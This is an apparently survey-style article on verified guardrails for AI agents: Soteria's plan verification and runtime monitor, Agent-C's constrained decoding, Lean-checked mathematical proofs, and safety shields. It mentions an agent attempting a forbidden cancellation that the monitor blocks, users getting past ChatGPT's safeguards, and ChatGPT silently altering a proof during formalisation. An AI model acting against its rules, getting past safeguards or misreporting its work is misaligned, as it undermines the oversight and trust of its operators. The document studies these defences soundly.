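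The review cites two other benchmarks as support. On BeSafe-Bench, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules. No gate was blocking its actions, so this result supports the view that safe completion is hard but gives little evidence about the effect of blocking. On SafeMind, an agent designed with safety in mind substantially narrowed the gap between completing tasks and acting safely, so the size of the gap depends on the agent's design. Neither benchmark counted toward the GRADE ratings.

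Another study in the review, Agent-C, found that enforcement can improve both compliance and task completion. Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses a solver while the model is writing a tool call. If the call would break a rule, the system generates a compliant one instead of only refusing. With GPT-5 on retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for complete compliance as Very Low too. Based on the enforcement studies, they recommend that companies measure how many tasks their agents complete safely as well as how many forbidden actions they block, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the exact figures.

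The review has its own limits. One person did the original screening, and the team did not keep the individual records. In September 2026, three of the researchers screened the results of a repeated search and agreed on 32 of 37 records. The repeated search found only 13 of the review's 38 studies, and all three researchers judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope. They also agreed that 11 papers missing from the review belonged in it, ten of which were already available at the time of the original search.

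## Soteria and plans verified before execution

An execution gate can block a bad action, but the agent may already have done something it cannot undo. Suppose an airline agent moves a customer to business class and then tries to cancel the booking. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the customer has paid for an upgrade she has no use for. Checking the whole plan before the first tool call could catch this. In their review, Dantas and colleagues rank whole-plan enforcement among the most pressing open problems.

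Soteria, a research system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *SOTERIA*). A language model writes a plan for each request, a verifier tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules, and a monitor checks each call again as the agent makes it. In the researchers' tests, agents under Soteria broke none of the rules and completed more tasks without a violation than agents under any of the alternatives.

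### Rules for one call and rules for many

Soteria works from two kinds of specification. One kind, the tool contract, covers a single tool and has a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that the output should then meet. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method as inputs, and a confirmation number as output.

A policy rule covers a sequence of calls. In the paper's main example, an airline agent must verify that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip before it cancels the reservation. If No-Flown is the tool that checks this, the rule is

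∀c ∈ Cancel ∃f ∈ No-Flown: f.step < c.step and f.reservation = c.reservation and f.result = true

In words, every cancellation c needs an earlier call f to No-Flown that returned "true" for the same reservation. Rules can also require a value to come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must depend on data from an earlier lookup of the reservation. These source requirements resemble the tags in CaMeL.

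A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People compare the draft with the policy clause by clause and write any missing rules by hand. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules. Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Each sub-plan has its own contract, so a larger plan can call it like a tool, and the verifier does not have to check its steps again.

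### A cancellation plan with a missing step

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. A second rule in the example allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes its plan as a graph of steps. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards determine which step can come next. In simplified form, the faulty plan in the paper is:

```
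LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)           -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since(resv.booked_at)    -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                         -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                            -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id, reason)                   -> DONE
```

The plan tests the age of the booking correctly but never calls No-Flown.

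Soteria turns the plan into proof obligations, which are formulas that must hold if the plan is correct. It passes them to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove them with an SMT solver, the kind of program that Amazon's checks use. The obligations cover three things:

- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition, given what the plan has established by that point.
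- The plan cannot get stuck. If it tested only for "under 24" and "over 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have no next step.
- Every path through the plan satisfies every policy rule.

For the policy rules, the verifier needs a history of calls, although no call has happened yet. Soteria therefore adds some bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. This includes a step counter and a log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions. At each point where the plan can end, Dafny must prove that the logs satisfy the rule. The faulty plan can end in two places:

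| End of the plan | Calls to Cancel | Calls to No-Flown | Flown-flight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONE | 1 | 0 | Broken |
| NOT_PERMITTED | 0 | 0 | Satisfied, because the agent cancels nothing |

Dafny cannot prove the rule for the path to DONE, because the cancellation requires a matching call in the log and the log is empty. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the failed rule to the model. The model can repair the plan by adding a step that calls No-Flown and continues only if the result is true. A plan that made the call but ignored the result would also fail. Because the proof covers every possible reservation, finding the fault doesn't require testing the plan on a passenger who has already flown.

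In the main tests, the model had up to eight retries. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the one with the strongest partial proof and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove. In a test on airline tasks, Soteria fully proved 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Plans cannot contain loops, and the proof holds only if the tool contracts describe the tools correctly. If No-Flown wrongly returns "true" for a passenger who has landed, the verified plan will cancel a used ticket. A plan can leave steps that need judgement, such as choosing suitable flights, to a language model. The proof then relies only on a stated condition, for example that every chosen flight has enough seats, which the software checks when the model's answer arrives.

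### A booking that is 26 hours old

Suppose the repaired plan is running, the passenger has not flown, and the booking turns out to be 26 hours old. The agent executing the plan receives it as a flowchart of the remaining steps, which the software shortens as results come in. Because the booking is more than 24 hours old, the software removes the cancellation step. Only NOT_PERMITTED remains, and the agent explains the refusal to the customer.

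The agent is still a language model and may try to cancel anyway. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the log of real calls and checks the result against the rules. It needs no solver, because by then it can compare the recorded values. The cancellation would break the 24-hour rule, so the monitor blocks it.

The agent can also recover from a refusal and complete the task. In another of the paper's examples, the agent looks up a reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call to No-Flown. The agent makes that call, which returns "true", and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows.

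In this guided mode, the agent can deviate from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified plan. If the customer asks in passing about a second reservation, RES456, the guided agent can look it up, but the strict agent can do so only if the plan includes that lookup.

The 24-hour rule simplifies the full airline rule, which also allows cancellation if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the passenger has insurance. The five-step plan would therefore wrongly refuse a business-class passenger's cancellation after 26 hours. None of the 24 airline rules forbids this, because they restrict what the agent may do but do not require it to grant valid requests. Only a sufficiently precise contract for the plan, or a test of the outcome, would expose the mistake.

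### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They added 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. The alternatives were an agent with no guardrail, a language model that judges each call (NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails), and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

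Soteria's agents broke no rules in any run, while the alternatives avoided violations in at most 93% of runs in any setting. In the paper, a task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. On that measure, Soteria led the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The last column below shows how many tasks the best alternative completed, with or without violations. All figures are percentages.

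| Tasks and model | Soteria | Best alternative, without violations | Best alternative, violations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 35.1 | 20.2 | 28.1 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
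| Retail, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 38.6 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 30.2 |

On the customer-service tasks, Soteria's average lead is about 25 points if violations count as failures and 13 points if they do not. So roughly half of the 25-point lead comes from completing more tasks, and the rest from completing them within the rules.

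On Toolathlon, Soteria never completed more tasks than the best alternative, and with the two Claude models it completed far fewer. Its lead there depends on rules such as reading a file back after writing it. Without a guardrail, Gemini completed six of the 43 tasks, but five of those runs broke a rule. In one run, an agent fetched experiment results and wrote them to a file, which broke three rules about looking before writing and checking afterwards. Those checks are sensible, especially if the file already holds something worth keeping, but skipping them is less serious than cancelling a used ticket.

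Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per customer-service task as an agent with no guardrail, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With Opus on airline tasks, the average cost rose from 32 to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models.

### What the 98 rules leave out

As with LeanGuard, the perfect score confirms only that the monitor works, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The rules were also not independent of the test, because He and colleagues corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while they audited the results.

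The published rules show some of the gaps. The airline offers $100 per passenger in compensation for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formal rule allows either amount, and another requires that the flight was cancelled or delayed. Neither rule connects the amount to the reason, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still count as fully conformant. Likewise, the formal cancellation rule lets any insured passenger cancel, while a longer version of the example plan also requires a health or weather reason.

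Other requirements cannot appear in the rules because they concern the conversation. None of the 57 formal rules for the airline and retail tasks mentions the customer's confirmation of an irreversible transaction, since a "yes" is not a tool call. He and colleagues checked only for missing rules that a monitor could enforce on the sequence of calls. An agent can therefore cancel without asking, or give the customer false information about the policy, without breaking any of the formal rules.

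### How much the plan contributes

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation and, in brackets, the percentage completed with or without one.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 (54) | 32 (58) |
| With verification | 46 (56) | 32 (56) |
| With verification and sub-plans | 50 (54) | 38 (62) |
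| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 60 (60) | 62 (62) |

Each task is worth two points, so verification by itself made almost no difference. The monitor produced the largest improvement. With Gemini, it eliminated the violations without reducing the number of completed tasks, which suggests the agent usually found a permitted way to finish after a refusal.

The plan may have helped it do so, but the study did not test Soteria's monitor without a plan. AgentSpec is the closest substitute, at 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, although it let some violations through. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, the gap between AgentSpec and Soteria shrank, with Soteria averaging 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. To save money, the researchers cut Soteria's planning retries from eight to three in that test,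 which probably explains part of the change.

The retail tasks provide better evidence that the plan helps. Without a guardrail, Opus took the required final action in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange an item, and the agent made 11 lookups, found the right product and then transferred the customer. Under Soteria, the same model completed the exchange in 11 calls. A plan that ends in a specific action seems to help an agent finish the task instead of handing it off, whether or not anyone has verified the plan.

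### Agent-C, which corrects calls as the model writes them

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, Agent-C, which has no overall plan and intervenes as the model writes each tool call.

When a customer asks about an order, the model may start to write a call that looks it up. The rule requires that an earlier search identified the customer and that the order belongs to that person. Agent-C lets the model write the tool's name and arguments, checks who owns the order, and adds the proposed call to the history. An SMT solver then determines whether any continuation of the history could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and makes the model choose again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. The model may then write the missing search instead.

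This method requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide. For GPT-5 and Claude, Agent-C therefore waits for the complete call, discards it if it breaks a rule, and prompts the model again. This gives the same guarantee but somewhat worse results. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the share of retail tasks completed within the rules was 42.1% with token-by-token control and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Repeated prompting also used more tokens.

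Agent-C's gains with GPT-5 thus come from repeated prompting. The starting conformance of 83.7% also appears to include 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. On the 165 ordinary tasks, average conformance without Agent-C was 85.7% in the detailed results. Completion on those tasks rose from 61.0% to 64.3% with Agent-C. Both the completion rates and the gain are lower than in the paper's summary. The open models gained far more because they broke more rules without Agent-C. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 25.5% to 53.3% on retail tasks.

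Agent-C can also handle rules that require a later step, such as closing a file after opening it. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether any required step is missing, and if one is, the session ends with an error. The proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally, so Agent-C cannot guarantee that the agent closes the file. Soteria's verifier checks that every successful path through the plan contains the required step, and its monitor checks for missing steps when the task is complete.

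Kamath and colleagues did include the customer's confirmation in their rules. They added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records approval in the history. But the agent calls this tool itself, so a model that misreads "let me think about it" as a yes can satisfy the rule.

Their results also give reason to question the size of Soteria's largest gain. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench within the rules. In the Soteria study, the newer Opus 4.6 scored 46.5% on the retail tasks in τ-bench's successor. The tasks, rules and simulated customers differ, and He and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting where they could. Still, the unguarded Opus agent may have been unusually weak, which would make Soteria's improvement look larger.

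### Why the verifier tax study came out differently

Agents using Agent-C or Soteria completed between 35% and 90% of airline and retail tasks within the rules. In the verifier tax experiment, agents did so on under 5% of tasks in almost every setting, with or without a verifier. Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies count as a violation.

Sah and colleagues used a separate audit script that counted any identifier not drawn from data the agent had retrieved. Read literally, this includes a name and postcode that the customer typed, so nearly every retail run would count as unsafe. Even a narrower reading includes the invented customer "John Doe".

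Soteria's rules would probably not catch that invention. Its retail rule for identifying customers requires only an earlier search by email address or by name and postcode. Agent-C's published example is stricter because the search must find the order's owner, but it accepts any email address that leads to the owner. A lucky guess could satisfy either rule, but the audit script would mark the run as unsafe.

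The gates also differ, because the verifier in that experiment was a language model. The other two studies also tested language models as judges, and on retail tasks the judge lowered safe completion with all seven models. Safe completion fell from 25.5% to 9.6% with Qwen3-32B and from 46.5% to 38.6% with Opus 4.6. The effect on airline tasks was mixed. These results are better evidence for a verifier tax than the original experiment provides, at least when the gate is a language model.

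A rule-based monitor without a plan can also reduce how often an agent completes tasks safely. In the Soteria study, AgentSpec reduced Opus's safe completion rate on retail tasks to 37.7%, but Kamath and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-32B's to 37.4%. The difference may be because Opus broke rules less often without a guardrail (in 12% of retail runs, compared with 62% for Qwen3-32B), so the monitor had fewer mistakes to correct.

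Model size does not explain the gap between the studies. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in the verifier tax experiment, yet it completed 11.3% of retail tasks within Agent-C's rules even without a guardrail. Agent-C's simulated customers may have been easier to work with because Claude Sonnet 4.5 played them. Sah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model instead and stopped conversations after 15 or 30 turns. Running their audit script on the logs from Agent-C and Soteria would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the rules.

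## Mathematical proofs checked by Lean

Separating the model from the checker works better for mathematical proofs than in any of the business systems. A proof is itself the finished product, and a program can check every step of it against fixed rules of logic. Soteria, by contrast, can prove a plan correct only if its contracts accurately describe the airline's tools, and an agent still has to carry out the plan.

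### A theorem and its proof

Lean, which AWS used to verify parts of Cedar, is a programming language for stating theorems and proving them. These lines prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. In words, if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The last three lines are the proof. They take k and m from the assumptions, set n to k + m, and leave the arithmetic to `omega`, a program that looks for proofs of facts like 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

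Lean expands these lines into a full proof in which every step applies a basic rule, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel would reject a proof with an invalid step regardless of whether the error came from a bug in `omega` or from a language model that guessed the last three lines after ten thousand failed attempts.

The trusted components are therefore the kernel, the computer that runs it, the axioms (which Lean accepts without proof) and the statement, including the definitions it uses. People can guard against a faulty kernel by also checking the proof with an independently written kernel. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions to check that they express the intended claim.

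A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. It may contain the word `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and triggers only a warning, or it may add an axiom that assumes the result. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that searches everything a theorem depends on for a hidden `sorry`. A separate part of the tool judges whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. It can judge wrongly, but its mistakes cannot make the tool count an unproved result as proved.

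### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to train a model as well as to check its answers. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method. Autoformalization supplied 80 million formal statements for training, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. When Lean accepted a proof, the network became more likely to try similar steps again, so nobody had to grade the attempts. Translation errors also mattered less than they do in a leave policy, because a proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof to learn from. Particle News reports that for difficult problems, the system also generated many variants and trained on them.

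The International Mathematical Olympiad is a six-problem contest for high-school students. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it solved four of the six. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI performance at the level of a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not have to interpret the English.

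### Gold medals in plain English

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded the proofs. An OpenAI researcher said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". Google DeepMind also announced that it had solved five problems and reached a gold-level score. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* reports that the Olympiad's president said his organisation could not validate the companies' methods.

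These results are the strongest evidence for the view that better models will make symbolic parts unnecessary. Within a year, a general-purpose model writing prose had overtaken a specialised system built around a formal checker. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown recalls that grade-school problems were still a standard test in 2024, and that models then outgrew one harder test after another. The OpenAI model also read the problems as people wrote them, so it skipped the translation into logic, where Amazon's leave rules and Soteria's airline rules lost some of their meaning. Prose reasoning works on questions that nobody can formalise, such as whether a lamp is faulty. Models could also learn to check proofs by reading them, as mathematicians did for centuries without a kernel. If model errors become rarer than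 those in hand-written specifications, a formal layer might add more mistakes than it removes.

But a model's capability does not certify any particular proof. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that accuracy is an average over many outputs, while certification applies to each one. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, someone who receives one of its proofs still doesn't know whether that proof is an exception. The Olympiad score itself depended on human graders, whereas Lean's kernel checks each proof it is given.

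How much this matters depends on how well a model can recognise its own failures. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth Olympiad problem, which its developers described to Scientific American as progress against made-up answers. If a model reliably leaves blank the problems it can't solve, readers learn something about the answers it does submit. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems under the name First Proof. Publicly available models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI used an internal model and at first estimated that at least six of its solutions were probably correct, then lowered that to at least five after one of the six turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that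 correctness is "hard to establish without expert review" for problems like these.

Having other models review a proof helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated it. Using the better reviewer clearly helped, but the three clean reviews were very weak evidence that the proof was correct, and nobody could have known that from reading them.

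### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal model, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The company wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it took responsibility for their correctness.

OpenAI's next collection was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, produced by posing roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research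 data, warns that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, and promises corrections. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. The company revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims and state hypotheses more clearly. Fakti relays OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

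Nobody has yet checked the whole collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant, one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones. His guess seems reasonable, since OSVerify reportedly found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed them, though the main conclusions held after correction.

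Lean has not always checked the main theorem of a family of manuscripts marked "yes". *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the collection, lists five families in its first pass whose Lean files cover only a companion result or supporting lemmas.

Checked proofs can also be close to unreadable, since Lean's kernel accepts any valid step, even a pointless one. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician quotes a colleague who would have rejected one of the papers as a journal editor. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared the Lean proofs in 96 of OpenAI's projects with those in mathlib, Lean's main library. It found that 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's projects were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, against 13% in mathlib.

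### When Lean proves a different theorem

One of OpenAI's manuscripts, HyperbolicObstruction, requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, as *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out and OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the formalisation. Whether this omission matters depends on the kind of claim. If a theorem is about every two-dimensional shape, a Lean proof without the condition still establishes it, because the proof covers shapes of every dimension. If a theorem claims that a two-dimensional example exists, the kernel's acceptance of the Lean version does not establish the manuscript's claim, because the example could have some other dimension.

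Mathematicians make this kind of mistake too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) took 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people formalised by hand and reviewed. An audit by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. For another seven, the published theorem was false as written because the journal article had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. Contributors to another collection, which has 3,604 formal statements, had corrected 511 misformalisations by October 2026. These audits give some support to the better-models view, since the models found errors that the kernel cannot detect.

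The Lean proof can also take a different route from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

The faulty proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this version, so the theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong.

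Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result, its September announcement that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses a different calculation and needs m + 5, which gives a weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that the code doesn't show that the paper's intermediate arguments are correct, and other mathematicians may want to reuse those arguments. OpenAI told Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026) that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

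Even when the Lean statement matches the written one, the result may be narrower than the publicity suggests. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists mathematically, and described this as part of a million-dollar prize problem. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory, and he considers OpenAI's proof one of those excluded. Woit is a hostile critic, but anyone can check his objection against the prize's published wording, whereas checking the proof in Lean would not settle it.

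Tools can reduce how much people have to read. The main theorem of one project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement, depends on 227 definitions and results. *LeanReviewBench* reports that software called Lean Compass selects 14 of them for a person to compare with the intended mathematics.

### Plans instead of proofs

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University proposed the same design for planning and called it LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and programs called critics test it. If the plan fails, the model gets feedback from the critics and tries again. The system returns a plan only if it passes the critics for hard requirements.

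The group's experiments used Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of them. With feedback from a plan checker, it solved 82% of a sample of 50. When the researchers replaced the terms in the same puzzles with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved only 10% even with the checker. A checker can reject bad plans, but it depends on the model to produce a good one.

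Later in 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles without any checker, but fewer than a quarter of a set with longer solutions. For short plans, the checker was no longer needed to compensate for a weak planner, only to certify that the plans were correct. Certification requires the rest of the system to accept the checker's verdict. Kong and colleagues hold that a model with a symbolic tool can regain correctness only if the tool counts as "the source of truth".

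Kong and colleagues' evidence comes from Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is far easier than filling it in. One neural solver got 98.3% of puzzles right on the kind it had trained on, but only 3.2% when the puzzles had fewer digits filled in. A stronger one got 89.5% right on the harder kind. They would consider their position refuted if a purely neural system broke the rules on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles. This test fits poorly with their main argument, because such a system would be remarkably capable, but a user with one finished grid would still have to check it.

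### What a refund lacks

A theorem in Lean has an exact statement, whose terms can be traced through their definitions to the axioms. Applying the word "faulty" in the shop's refund policy requires someone to judge whether a flickering lamp counts. Showing that the shop's system followed the rule did not show that it completed the customer's task correctly. In Lean, the task is to prove the statement, and any proof that obeys the rules does so. The only remaining dispute is whether the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem.

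Checking a proof also takes less work than discovering it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Anyone with the finished files can run the kernel again without repeating the search. Checking a refund decision may take more work than making it, because someone has to read the conversation, find the right order and perhaps inspect the lamp.

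Failed proofs have no side effects. AlphaProof could discard any number of wrong attempts during training, and OpenAI's model could fail on thousands of problems before anyone outside the company saw a manuscript. Kambhampati's loop works for the same reason, since its critics test plans before anyone carries them out. A customer-service agent can redraft a reply many times before sending it, but it can't test refunds by issuing them, because each one pays out money.

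## Guaranteed safe AI and the need for a model of the world

A Lean proof concerns only symbols and rules, so no event outside the computer can make it wrong. A proof that an AI system won't hurt anyone also needs a description of how the world responds to what the system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes such proofs for powerful AI systems. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

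### Three components

The guarantee has three components. A world model takes the current state and an action by the AI and returns what could happen next, with probabilities where somebody can estimate them. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Formally, it scores each combination of AI system and world model between 0 and 1, for example by the probability that nobody gets hurt. A verifier calculates or bounds that score and produces evidence that other people can check. Ideally, public deliberation should determine the acceptable level of risk.

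Nobody has to understand the AI, because its outputs reach the world only after the verifier has approved them. Dalrymple and colleagues want this approach for the most dangerous systems because tests can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without an intervention, but that record could mean little if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A proof also depends on assumptions about other drivers, but engineers have to write those assumptions into the world model, where a regulator can dispute them.

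### Commands and their effects

An execution gate applies rules to what an agent requests. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish these rules, which relate an AI's inputs to its outputs, from rules that relate inputs to outcomes. The difference is small for a refund, since the call itself sets the amount, but large for a chatbot's advice, because whether the advice does harm depends on facts about the reader and on what the reader does next.

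*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres. The controller must therefore refuse to open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, rather than only when it is full. Engineers can work out that limit only by combining the rule against overflowing with a model of the tank.

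### A robot near a pit

Alshiekh and colleagues apply this reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Before training, software computes a *shield* from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. At each step, the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

A grid of nine cells is enough to show the calculation:

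```
A1    A2    A3 (slope)
B1    B2    B3 (slope)
C1    C2    C3 (pit)
```

The robot can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west, and the outer walls stop it. On the slope it slides one cell south whatever it does. It must never enter the pit. The software works backwards:

1. Remove C3, the pit.
2. Remove B3, because every action there ends in C3.
3. Remove A3, because every action there ends in B3.
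4. Stop, because in each of the other six cells the robot has an action that keeps it among the six.

The shield allows an action only if it is certain to end in one of those six cells, so it forbids going east from A2, B2 and C2 and allows everything else. A rule that banned only direct steps into the pit would let the robot go east from A2, after which it could no longer avoid falling in. Where the environment can respond in several ways, the software assumes the worst response. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way enforces the specification and forbids no more than the model requires.

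Suppose that a leaking pipe has made C2 slippery, so that any move the robot attempts there takes it east. The shield's model still has C2 as dry floor, so the shield lets the robot go north from C2, and the robot slips into the pit. The shield worked as designed, and the proof about the dry floor is still valid. With a correct model, the shield would have allowed the robot only to stay put in C2.

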